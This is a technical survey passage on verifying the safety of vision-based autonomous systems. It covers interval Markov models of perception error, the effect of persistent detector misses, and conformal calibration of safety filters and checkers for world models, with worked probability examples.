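Two steps of the published model can be worked through by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The network often mistakes this heading for "left", which, together with errors in position, makes the controller turn right with probability 26.6%. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. The next estimate usually makes the controller turn back, but with probability 3.7% it turns right again, and the heading exceeds the permitted 35 degrees. This sequence has probability 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The first mistake is harmless by itself, and the model gives the probability that a second one follows before the aircraft recovers.

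PRISM did such calculations for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. The researchers also added a run-time guard, a set of rules on the network's internal values that rejects images the network will probably misread. The guard rejected 17.9% of the images. On the rest, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated probability of an accident fell.

The system takes another image after each rejection and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The model treats the rejections as independent, which makes the probability of ten in a row 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. But the next image shows nearly the same scene in the same light. If a rejected image always led to another rejection, the probability of ten in a row would be 17.9%.

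The estimated rates can also be wrong because the sample is finite. The researchers used the tool FACT to compute confidence intervals for the final safety probabilities, but it could handle at most four steps within two hours. Even that required them to delete from the model every error that had not occurred in the data. For example, the network never placed an aircraft from the far-right band to the left of the line in 629 images, so this error had zero probability in the model, but at 95% confidence the data are compatible with a rate of nearly 0.5%. In the one case that FACT could solve both with and without these errors, deleting them made very little difference.

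### Intervals in place of single rates

An interval Markov decision process builds the uncertainty into the model by replacing each probability P(s′ | s, a) with an interval. The true probabilities can be any values in these intervals that add up to 1. The model checker returns a lower and an upper bound on the probability of safety. For the lower bound, it uses the least favourable probabilities as well as the least favourable actions.

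The intervals usually come from the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for yes-or-no data. For a 95% interval and k misses in n images, the upper limit is the miss rate at which the probability of k or fewer misses is 2.5%. The lower limit is the miss rate at which the probability of k or more misses is 2.5%.

With 50 misses in 1,000 images, the interval for the miss rate is 3.7% to 6.5%. In the braking example, the transition to the next image without braking has a probability interval of 0.037 to 0.065, and the transition to braking has an interval of 0.935 to 0.963. If misses are independent, the probability of a crash is between about 0.00005 and 0.0003.

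### Conservative Perception Models

These intervals still leave out one source of error. A confidence interval covers the average detection rate in a bin, but the rate can vary within the bin, and the car may spend the critical moments where it is lowest. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, released in March 2025, Cleaveland and colleagues correct for this. After dividing the states into bins, they do the following:

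1. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin. For an overall failure probability α and N bins, each interval may fail with probability α/N.
2. Fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the whole data set. It predicts the detection rate from the state.
3. In each bin, take the difference δ between the highest and lowest values of the curve, and extend the interval by δ in both directions.

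Extending by δ is enough if the true detection rate varies by at most δ within the bin. The average rate lies between the lowest and highest rates, so neither is more than δ from it, wherever in the bin the images came from.

The choice of bin width involves a trade-off. In their first experiment, a synthetic detector sees an obstacle d metres away with probability 1/(1 + exp((d − 35)/10)), which is 50% at 35 metres and 92% at 10 metres. Suppose 1,000 images are spread evenly over the stretch from 30 to 40 metres, and the intervals for this stretch must all hold with 95% confidence. For the bin centred on 35 metres, the calculation gives roughly:

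| Bin width | Images in the bin | Sampling error | δ | Final interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | ±3% | 24% | 22% to 78% |
| 1 m | 100 | ±14% | 2.5% | 33% to 67% |
| 0.1 m | 10 | ±43% | 0.25% | 6% to 94% |

Wide bins contain enough data but too much variation, while in very narrow bins sampling error is the main source of error. Narrow bins also make the model larger and slower to check.

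The model checker analyzes the composition of this perception model with a model of the controller and dynamics. The second model must be conservative too, meaning that for every bin and detector output, it includes every bin the real car could reach next. The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − α over the data, the car's true probability of safety lies between the model checker's two bounds.

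If every interval contains the true detection rates in its bin, then in any state the real detector reports the obstacle with a probability the model permits, and each report leads to a next state the model includes. The real system is therefore one of the possibilities over which the model checker takes its minimum and maximum. By the union bound, all N intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − α.

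The theorem depends on the assumption about δ. Cleaveland and colleagues say this assumption largely held in their experiments, but it is not guaranteed for a real detector. A logistic curve as a function of distance can only rise or only fall, so it would not show a dip in detection caused by glare at one particular distance.

### The braking experiments

In both experiments, a car approaches a stationary obstacle from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and it fails if it comes within 5 metres of the obstacle. The controller is memoryless and brakes only while the detector reports the obstacle, so each miss releases the brakes for one step.

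With the synthetic detector, the computed bounds contained the simulated safety probability for every bin width. When the intervals were not extended by δ, the bounds contained it only for very small bins. Extending the intervals by 0.7δ was also enough, so the full correction was larger than necessary here. However, the synthetic detector meets the method's assumptions by design, since its detection rate follows a logistic curve exactly and each detection is an independent random draw.

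The second experiment used YOLO11, an object-detection network, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 labelled images from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times from the faster start, and the car crashed in 330 of those runs. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the probability of a crash.

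For every bin width, the full method's bounds contained the whole range of safety probabilities compatible with these crashes. Without the extension, the bounds did so only for small bins, and with single estimated rates instead of intervals, they never did. A fourth version, which took its intervals directly from the logistic regression, had worked almost perfectly for the synthetic detector but failed for YOLO11 with small bins. This suggests that a logistic curve describes YOLO11 less well than it describes the synthetic detector.

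The result supports the claim that the method avoids overstating safety, even when the perception data come from a different speed. It does not show that the method could certify a safe car, because the car tested crashed in two out of three approaches. Wide bounds also contain the true value more easily, and Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are quite conservative when the bins are large.

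### When misses persist

All of these models, including those with intervals, assume that the probability of a miss depends only on the current state. In the braking example, the interval model limits the probability of a miss to 6.5% at each step, even immediately after another miss. Let q be the probability of a miss immediately after another miss. With an overall miss rate of 5%, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.05q². That is 0.000125 if q is 5%, but 0.0125 if q is 50% and about 0.04 if q is 90%. The interval model's upper limit for three misses in a row, 0.0003, is far too low in the last two cases.

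Misses persist in real driving data. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show an example from KITTI, a set of recordings from real driving, in which a detector loses a distant black car for three steps and then finds it again. If a tracker starts with a 99.9% probability that the car exists and treats misses as independent, with a rate of 5%, that probability falls to 11% after the three misses. If the tracker allows for a temporary condition in which the car is undetectable, the probability falls only to 87.5%. With the paper's parameters for this condition, three misses right after a detection have a probability of about 0.7%, more than 50 times the figure for independent misses.

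The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the miss rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) simulated a car following another vehicle to a red light, and varied the detection rate and the length of the gaps. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further, while the length of the longest gap had a much larger effect. Some cars with low detection rates avoided collisions because their gaps were short.

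They also found a case in which brief errors were dangerous. A jaywalking pedestrian was visible in every image, but the tracker kept treating the pedestrian as a new object, so the car could not estimate the pedestrian's speed. When this happened in nearly half the images, the car failed to brake. Whether one error is harmless therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses the sequence.

A Markov model can represent the persistence of misses if its state records whether the last image was a miss. Engineers estimate separate miss rates after a miss and after a detection. This requires labelled images in sequence, and there may be few misses to learn from. If 1,000 images contain 50 misses and another miss follows 25 of them, the 95% interval for q, the probability that a miss follows a miss, is about 36% to 64%. Even if the overall miss rate is exactly 5%, the probability of three misses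 in a row could be from 0.6% to 2.1%.

Persistence also makes the Clopper–Pearson intervals for the miss rate too narrow, because they assume independent images. The 181,000 CARLA images come from only 500 approaches, and each approach contributes about nine images to each 5-metre bin. If those nine usually have the same outcome, the roughly 4,300 images in a bin are equivalent to only 500 independent ones, and a correct interval would be nearly three times as wide.

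### Bins with little data

Dangerous states often have the fewest images, because a competent driver avoids them. A bin with 20 images and no misses has a 95% interval for the miss rate of 0 to 17%, and a bin with no images has an interval of 0 to 100%.

An interval that starts at zero and extends above it causes a further problem, because it leaves open whether the move is possible. The algorithms that Cleaveland and colleagues use depend on which moves are possible, so every interval must either lie entirely above zero or consist of zero alone. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that, for one data-driven construction, enough samples ensure that every interval meets this condition. A very rare error can require a very large number of samples.

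In a simulator, engineers can collect the same amount of data everywhere. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* tested an agent that moves towards a waypoint it can locate only roughly. The researchers divided the area into 576 square tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. Model checking bounded the probability of success between 58% and 100%, and the agent succeeded in all its test runs under the original conditions. Larger tiles would each contain more data but make the dynamics less precise. When the researchers widened the tiles from 0.75 to 1 unit, the guaranteed probability of success fell from 69.5% to 3.6%.

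### Confidence in all the intervals at once

Dividing the failure probability among many bins widens each bin's confidence interval only moderately. With 20 bins and 95% overall confidence, the interval for 50 misses in 1,000 images grows from 3.7%–6.5% to 3.2%–7.4%. Splitting the same 1,000 images among the 20 bins would widen the intervals far more.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, explain that the union bound is still too cautious because the rates for different labels in one state come from the same images, so each extra count for one label leaves one fewer for the others. A method that estimates all of a state's rates together could give tighter intervals. Assuming only that the intervals fail independently gains almost nothing. Their taxiing model has 16 states and 16 labels, so it needs 256 intervals. For 95% overall confidence,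 the union bound lets each interval fail with probability 0.0195%, and independence raises this only to 0.0200%.

Skipping the correction is a more serious mistake. As printed, the algorithm in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* divides the failure probability among the possible estimates in each tile, but not among the tiles. The paper's Mountain Car model has 1,008 tiles. If each tile has a 5% failure probability, up to 50 tiles could be expected to have at least one wrong interval, although Clopper–Pearson intervals usually fail less often than their stated rate. The intervals would have to be wider to give 95% confidence in the whole model.

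### Using the rates while the machine runs

Scarbro and Mangal also use the intervals during operation to build a shield, a program that blocks actions that might be unsafe. The shield has no access to the true state, so it uses the known dynamics, the error intervals and all the labels so far to compute a range for the probability of being in each state. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability throughout that range.

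A test of the interval shield on the taxiing benchmark used 200 simulated runs of 20 steps, with error rates drawn from within the intervals. At the settings with the fewest failures, 25.5% of runs with the interval shield ended in a failure, compared with 35.5% for a shield that used single estimated rates. But the interval shield left the aircraft with no permitted action in 21.5% of runs, compared with 15.5% for the other shield. On two larger benchmarks, a cart that balances a pole and a vehicle that must refuel, computing the ranges was too slow to be practical.

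## Calibrating the safety detector itself

The methods described so far all relate a network's output to a true state with physical coordinates, such as metres from the lane's centre. A world model's latent state has no such coordinates. It may consist of a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, learned because they help predict the next latent state. An error of 0.3 in the 57th number has no known physical meaning, so nobody can work out whether a controller tolerates it.

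Engineers can tell whether an action ended badly, for instance whether a robot spilled rice or a ball hit a wall. With enough labelled outcomes, they can bound the detector's miss rate directly, without estimating the state.

Most of this work concerns safety filters, which check each action a planner proposes. If the detector classifies the action as safe, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with a backup action such as braking.

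### A threshold from hazards alone

Suppose the detector gives each proposed action a danger score, with higher scores for more dangerous actions. The filter needs a threshold above which it refuses, and engineers can compute one as follows:

1. Fix the detector. Collect n hazards that played no part in training, and compute their danger scores.
2. Choose d, the acceptable probability of missing a hazard.
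3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let τ be the k-th smallest, where k = floor(d(n+1)) and "floor" means rounding down.
4. Refuse every action with a score of τ or more.

If a new hazard is exchangeable with the n calibration hazards, the filter accepts it with probability at most d. This follows from the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction, applied to the lowest scores. The filter accepts a new hazard only if its score is among the k lowest of all n+1, which has probability at most k/(n+1).

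Mootz and colleagues use 598 hazards and d = 0.02. Since 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, which rounds down to k = 11, the threshold is the 11th smallest score. If no scores are equal, ten of the calibration hazards score below it, and a new hazard does so with probability 11/599, or about 1.8%. Because k must be at least 1, a 2% bound requires at least 49 hazards and a 0.1% bound requires at least 999.

This calculation uses only hazardous cases, because a detector can meet a tight bound on its overall error rate and still miss many hazards. In the data of Mootz and colleagues, about 17% of the recorded actions were hazards. A detector that is wrong in 2% of all cases could make all its errors on hazards and so miss about 12% of them. If one action in 100 were a hazard, a detector could miss every hazard and still be right 99% of the time.

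The toy loop shows how this differs from a bound on the state. An offset above 0.8 counted as a hazard, so with an error bound of 0.1 the alarm had to fire at an estimate of 0.7. If we instead calibrate the alarm on 99 images of cars beyond 0.8 and allow 5% misses, the threshold is the fifth smallest estimate, perhaps 0.77. The threshold can be higher because most cars in the sample are well past 0.8, where an error of 0.1 still leaves the estimate above it. The alarm is therefore more likely to miss a car at 0.81 than one at 0.95, and the 5% is an average over all cars beyond 0.8.

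Before this idea was used with world models, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied it to a driver-warning system and a grasping robot in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They ask whether 30 examples of dangerous situations are enough to guarantee a miss rate of 5%. Ordinary testing can't guarantee this, because even if a warning system catches all 30, the 95% confidence upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the smallest of the 30 scores. A new hazard scores below that threshold, and is missed, with probability 1/31, or 3.2%. This guarantee is weaker because the 3.2% is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn.

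The guarantee holds for any danger score, however poor. A poor score only causes more false alarms. Luo and colleagues kept the false alarm rate below 1% in many of their tests.

The choice of calibration examples can also determine which states count as unsafe. The filter in *AnySafe* (2025) measures how similar a latent state is to a given failure, and the calibrated threshold sets how close to that failure the system may come. Different calibration sets produced unsafe sets of different sizes, and in test runs the system kept the required distance.

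### Safe, unsafe or both

Conformal prediction more commonly produces a set of labels. It computes a nonconformity score for each possible label, which here measures how badly the label fits the input. It then keeps the labels whose scores don't exceed a calibrated threshold. For a safety predicate, the result is {safe}, {unsafe}, both labels, or occasionally neither. The set contains the true label with a chosen probability, say 95%. When the allowed error is small, uncertain inputs tend to get both labels. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (2024) calls the inputs whose set is {safe} a conformal safety region.

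The answer "both" is always correct but gives no information about which label is true. A planner should treat it as unsafe. A verifier should leave the label open, just as unknown moves were left open in the last section's Markov decision processes, and prove that the system is safe whichever label is true.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a robot that builds a labelled map as it moves. Suppose the robot has to stay 1 metre away from trees and 3 metres from cars. If the label set for part of the map contains both "tree" and "car", the planner keeps 3 metres away. If this leaves no path to the goal, the robot explores and takes more images until the label sets shrink enough for a path to exist.

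The guarantee covers a whole mission because each calibration environment contributes a single score, which is the worst labelling error across all parts of the map, all times and all paths. In practice, a computed score covers only a finite number of paths per environment, so it may be too low.

The chosen error probability does not apply to the cases where the detector gives a single label. Suppose 5% of all sets are wrong, none is empty, and 60% contain both labels. A set with both labels cannot be wrong, so all the errors are among the remaining 40%, and one in eight single-label answers is wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, point out that several earlier papers gave incorrect formulas for this rate. They also distinguish two kinds of refusal. A set with both labels means the detector cannot tell them apart, while an empty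 set means neither label fits, which suggests an unfamiliar input. A safety filter should refuse in both cases.

Suppose engineers build label sets by calibrating the threshold for "unsafe" on hazards alone and the threshold for "safe" on safe cases alone. A hazard's label set then omits "unsafe" with probability at most d, so a filter that accepts only {safe} accepts a hazard with probability at most d. Hazard-only calibration is the same procedure without the threshold for "safe". That threshold mainly separates {unsafe} from {safe, unsafe}, and a filter that refuses both treats these sets the same way. The distinction is useful to a robot that can take another image, because the second image might settle an uncertain case.

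The earlier *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) presents a monitor that predicts whether a system can reach an unsafe state. A second classifier, trained on the conformal uncertainty values, decides which predictions to discard. Discarding more predictions prevents more errors, but the monitor then gives fewer answers.

### Scoring an imagined future

The pouring robot from the first section uses a hazard-only threshold. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes the procedure. The robot's policy proposes 16 small actions at a time, and the world model predicts their result as eight future frames. A classifier gives each predicted frame a probability of failure, and the highest of the eight is the danger score. If the score is below the threshold, the robot carries out the first half of the actions and repeats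 the check; otherwise it stops moving.

To calibrate the filter, the researchers let the robot spill rice 50 times and scored the actions that caused each spill. They allowed a miss rate of 12%, so the threshold was the sixth smallest score. This was 0.24 for the model with both a camera and a touch sensor, but only 0.02 for the camera-only model, which had assigned many of the spills a very low probability.

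In 50 new trials with a filled bottle, the robot spilled in 14% with each filter, close to the target. With empty bottles, the camera-only filter refused far more of the harmless pours than the other filter did.

This score comes from the world model's predictions, so the calibration already accounts for errors in them. If the model fails to predict a spill that then happens, the spill gets a low score, which can lower the threshold. The engineers therefore don't need a separate bound on the prediction error. However, the threshold depends on the policy that caused the calibration spills.

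Calibration determines when the filter intervenes, but it cannot improve the backup action. In another experiment, a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With a filter trained on ordinary camera images, the robot left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials. The filter had learned its backup policy inside a world model that represented temperature poorly, so it had not reliably learned that lifting the pan helps. The researchers then trained a world model to predict infrared images as well. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, still using only the ordinary camera.

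### What a refusal has to achieve

A bound on missed hazards implies something about closed-loop safety only if refusing an action keeps the machine safe. Mootz and colleagues build this condition into their definition of a hazard. They call a state recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends in a set of safe states that it never leaves. An action is a hazard if it takes the system out of the recoverable states, even if no failure has occurred yet.

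The car in the braking example needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 45 metres from an obstacle and drives on for half a second at 20 metres per second, it will be 35 metres away and unable to stop in time. Driving on is therefore a hazard, even though the collision happens later.

The safety argument has two steps, for a system with deterministic dynamics and a backup policy that depends only on the state:

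- The backup action never leads out of the recoverable states. After one backup step, the rest of the same safe run still lies ahead, and it ends in the set that the backup policy never leaves.
- The system can therefore leave the recoverable states only if the filter accepts a hazard. Starting from a recoverable state, this happens in one step with probability at most d.

The recoverable states are thus an invariant that the system can leave only through a miss. The bound covers a single step. If a planner proposes ten hazards during a run and the bound holds for each at d = 2%, the union bound guarantees only that the probability of at least one miss is no more than 20%. Whether the single-step bound holds for the planner's hazards depends on how closely they resemble the calibration hazards.

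### The same miss rate on three latents

The bound holds for any score, so it does not show whether a filter is useful. Mootz and colleagues compared three filters with the same bound. In their test, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The system measures the ball's position and speed directly, but the block appears only in the camera images. Each action consists of five pushes, and a hazard occurs if the ball hits the block or a wall during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

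The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions. The researchers took one hazard from each calibration episode that had at least one, which gave 598 hazards. They took only one per episode because hazards from the same episode would share a block position and would not be independent.

The filters use the same small classifier but different latent states:

- The planner latent has 192 numbers and comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
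- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model, which in this case also learned to predict the safety label.
- The safety latent has 20 numbers and comes from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards missed, among those caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
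| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |

All three filters miss about 2% of hazards, as the theorem predicts (the two figures of 2.1% are within sampling error). But the filters on the first two latents reject about twice as many safe actions as the one on the safety latent, and they miss far more of the hazards that the block causes. The 2% bound applies to the average over all hazards, most of which involve walls, so a filter can satisfy it while missing many hazards of a rarer kind.

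To check whether the latents represent the block at all, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position. The same action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner latent gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the jointly trained latent was correct on both scenes in 10% of pairs, and the filter on the safety latent was correct on both in 86%.

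Engineers could reduce the miss rate for block hazards to 2% by calibrating on those hazards alone. With the planner latent, the filter would then reject even more safe actions, because it cannot react to the block.

A guarantee on a poor latent can force a filter to refuse safe actions, and overlap measures this loss. Mootz and colleagues divide each latent space into 100 cells and the actions into nine groups, so that every recorded action falls into one combined cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse those hazards only by refusing the whole cell, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse while accepting no hazard in the data.

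The measured overlap depends on the size of the cells. With 200 latent cells instead of 100, it falls to about 85% for the planner latent and 37% for the safety latent, and if every cell held only one action, it would be zero for any latent. A real classifier can also distinguish cases within a cell, which is why the filter on the planner latent refuses 30% instead of 96%. Overlap is useful only for roughly ranking latents at the same resolution. For example, the jointly trained latent has slightly less overlap than the planner latent, but its filter refused slightly more.

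Refusals also depend on how well the classifier can use its input. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when given the true positions of the ball and the block, more than with the safety latent, even though the true state contains all the relevant information.

With a stricter bound, a poor latent makes the filter refuse more safe actions. If the filter may miss only 0.2% of hazards, it refuses 67% of safe actions on the planner latent and 28% on the safety latent. If it may miss 20%, the refusal rate is about 4% on all three latents.

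Finally, the researchers ran the planner with each filter for 150 episodes. Without a filter, 48% of episodes ended with the ball touching a wall or the block. The filter on the safety latent reduced this to 7%, and the ball still reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same as without a filter. The filter on the planner latent allowed contact in 4% of episodes, but the ball reached 39% of the goals because the filter usually stopped it on the way. Compared with the planner latent, the better safety latent therefore let the ball reach more goals but did not reduce contact.

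### Planning with a calibrated checker

A filter judges actions that a planner has already chosen. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, instead build the calibrated detector into the planner, so that it looks for safe actions from the start. Their method combines four parts:

1. **A constraint checker.** A small network gives each latent state a score, which is positive if the state looks safe. The researchers calibrate it on held-out images of constraint violations only. This is the same rule as before with the sign reversed, so a state passes only if its score is at least a threshold η. The threshold cannot fall below zero, so calibration can only make the checker stricter.
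2. **Error ellipsoids.** The world model's predictions of the next latent state have errors. For an error e, the nonconformity score is eᵀΣ⁻¹e, where the matrix Σ describes how large the errors tend to be in each direction. Split conformal prediction gives a bound q on this score, and the errors with eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ q form an ellipsoid.
3. **An in-domain set.** Another ellipsoid contains about 90% of the latent states in the calibration data. The planner must stay inside it, because nobody has measured the world model's errors elsewhere.
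4. **Robust planning.** The planner chooses a path through the latent space together with feedback rules that correct deviations from it. It then computes a tube around the path, which is a sequence of reachable sets for all errors inside the ellipsoids. The whole tube has to pass the checker and stay in the in-domain set.

The tube matters because the researchers calibrated the checker on latent states computed from images, but during planning the checker receives only latent states that the world model predicts. If the whole tube passes the check and the latent state computed from the next real image lies inside the tube, that state passes too.

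Nath and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In the reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to avoid a range of folded positions. In the cube task, a robot arm moves a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres, although the unconstrained planner tends to lift it higher. In the rope task, two arms carry a rope over a bump on a table. The table shows the percentage of runs that violated no constraint:

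| | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checker and in-domain set, no tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Checker only | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| No safety constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

Without tubes, the planner can choose a path that only just passes the checker, and a small prediction error then takes the real system over the limit. The tubes made a large difference in the cube and rope tasks but none in the reacher task, where the checker alone was enough. The in-domain set had little effect by itself and was associated with slightly worse results in the rope task.

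These figures come from about 35 runs per task. The full method kept the cube task safe in 33 of 35 runs, which is consistent with a true rate from 81% to 99%. The tubes only slightly worsened the other measured results. Planning took 4% to 9% longer in the cube and rope tasks, and the rope reached its goal in 89% of runs instead of 92%.

### The checker's misses are outside the theorem

The theorem in *Pixels to Proofs* guarantees that the latent state stays inside the tube for all T steps of a plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof gives each step a failure probability of δ/T and applies the union bound. It also assumes that the planner's tube is correct for every error in the ellipsoids, although the planner computes the tube from a linear approximation of the world model.

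The real system can violate the constraint even when its latent state stays inside the tube, if the checker wrongly passes that state. Nath and colleagues separately guarantee that the checker recognises a new violation with a chosen probability, but the theorem's 1 − δ does not include that probability.

A guarantee about the real constraint would have to add the two. If the checker misses a violation with probability at most d and this holds at every step of the plan, the union bound gives a total failure probability of at most

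δ + Td.

With δ = 10%, d = 1% and the ten-step plans of the cube and rope tasks, the sum is 20%. It covers only one plan, but the system replans after every step and a run can be much longer than ten steps. The sum is also valid only if the violations the planner encounters resemble the images used to calibrate the checker.

The researchers set the failure probability for the prediction errors to 10% in the reacher and cube tasks and 40% in the rope task. Even if the 40% applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% probability that the rope's latent state stays in its tube. All 35 rope runs were safe, so the experiments are much stronger evidence for this system than the theorem.

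The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix, they come from the same expert runs as the models' training data. If the world model was trained on the same transitions, its errors on them would be smaller than on new ones, and the ellipsoids would be too small.

### A probability instead of a label

When a detector cannot distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones, it can still report how likely each is. If half the bottles in the pouring task are full, a camera-only detector should report a 50% probability that pouring is safe.

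In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) develop detectors that use a short history of images to estimate the probability that a system will be safe a given number of steps later. They call this probability the safety chance. They tested the detectors on a simulated racing car, a cart that balances a pole, and a small physical racing car. Safe and unsafe labels become unreliable when the detector predicts far ahead. For the simulated car, one network labeled 27% of the unsafe cases as safe when predicting 60 steps ahead, and 54% when predicting 180 steps ahead.

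A network's raw confidence is usually not an accurate probability. Mao and colleagues correct it in two stages. They first fit a curve that converts the confidence into a probability, so that about 90% of the cases with a predicted chance of 90% turn out safe. They then bound the remaining error:

1. Sort the predictions on a validation set and divide them into bins with equal numbers of cases.
2. Draw many random batches from each bin. For each batch, take the difference between the average predicted chance and the fraction of cases that were safe.
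3. Use these differences as nonconformity scores and compute a conformal bound c for the bin.

A predicted chance p then becomes the interval from p − c to p + c. With a 95% target, the bounds held for 96% to 99% of the errors on test data. The bounds averaged 0.09 for the simulated car, 0.04 for the cart and 0.06 for the physical car. A prediction of 90% for the simulated car would typically become an interval from 81% to 99%.

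The theorem bounds the average error over a batch, not the error of a single prediction. Suppose half the cases in a bin come from straight stretches of track, where the car is certain to stay safe, and half from corners, where its chance is 80%. A prediction of 90% for every case has no average error, but it understates the risk in the corners by half. The batches are also repeated draws from one fixed set of cases, so the theorem does not account for the chance that this set is unrepresentative. The results on separate test data are better evidence on that point.

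A calibrated safety probability also does not bound the fraction of hazards that a detector misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed actions are hazards, and the detector gives every action a 98% probability of being safe. The detector is perfectly calibrated, but a filter that accepts anything above 95% would let all 20 hazards through. Calibrating the threshold on hazards alone would make the filter reject every action, because all the scores are equal.

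Hazards can make up a large share of the actions a filter accepts even when its miss rate is low. Suppose 500 of 1,000 actions are hazards, and a filter with a 2% miss rate accepts ten of them. If it also refuses 90% of the 500 safe actions, it accepts 50 of those, so one in six of the actions it accepts is a hazard.

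## What does the stated probability cover?

Mootz and colleagues guarantee that their filter misses a new hazard with probability at most 2%. This figure applies to one proposed action and is an average over all hazards and all the calibration sets they might have collected. Geng and colleagues' 95% guarantee applies to a complete run. In an interval model, 95% is usually the confidence that the measured error rates are right, and the probability of safety is a separate number. Anyone who compares such figures without converting them can be wrong by a large factor.

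### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The conformal guarantee is a probability over two random draws, the calibration set and the new case. But engineers usually draw the calibration set only once and install the resulting threshold in every machine. If that set happens to be unrepresentative, the whole fleet can miss too many hazards, and more driving does not average this out.

Mootz and colleagues use the 11th smallest of 598 danger scores as their threshold. Suppose that the hazards are independent and the scores continuous, so that no two are equal. Replace each score by the share of all possible hazards that score lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the detector, and the filter's true miss rate is the 11th smallest of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that such a value follows a Beta distribution. With the k-th smallest of n scores as the threshold,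 the true miss rate follows

Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with mean k/(n + 1).

Here the true miss rate varies across calibration sets as Beta(11, 588), which has a mean of 1.8% and a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points. For nine calibration sets out of ten, it lies between about 1.0% and 2.8%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the tail determines how often a calibration set leads to a miss rate that is too high.

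About one calibration set in three gives a filter that misses more than 2% of hazards. This happens exactly when at most ten of the 598 calibration hazards are among the lowest-scoring 2% of all possible hazards, because the 11th smallest calibration score then lies above that group. Each calibration hazard has a 2% chance of being in the group, so the binomial probability of ten or fewer is 35%.

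Collecting more calibration data reduces how far the true error rate exceeds the target, but not how often. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example with 500 calibration cases and a target of 10%, where 48% of calibration sets lead to a true error rate above the target. The standard deviation of that rate is only 1.3 percentage points, so most of these sets lead to a rate only slightly above the target.

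### Choosing a stricter rank

The same count shows how to get a guarantee for the calibration set in hand. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that the true miss rate is at most d, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, if the rank k satisfies

P(Binomial(n, d) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ.

For 598 hazards and d = 2%, this gives:

| Threshold | Average miss rate | Calibration sets with a true miss rate above 2% |
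|---|---|---|
| 11th smallest score | 1.8% | 35% |
| 7th smallest score | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 5th smallest score | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The 7th smallest score therefore gives 95% confidence, and the 5th smallest gives 99%, but these thresholds make the filter refuse more actions. Mootz and colleagues tested the 5th smallest score, which is also the threshold for an average bound of 1%. With it, the filter on the safety latent refused 20.5% of safe actions instead of 16.1%, and the filter on the planner latent refused 40.2% instead of 30.2%.

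The minimum sample is also larger: an average bound of 2% needs at least 49 hazards, while 95% confidence in a 2% bound needs at least 149. With fewer than 149, even using the smallest score as the threshold does not give 95% confidence.

Lindemann and colleagues present a simpler rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the required coverage by √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 598 hazards and 95% confidence, this correction is 5 percentage points, which is more than the allowed 2% miss rate, so the rule gives no usable threshold. The exact binomial calculation is therefore worth doing when the allowed miss rate is small.

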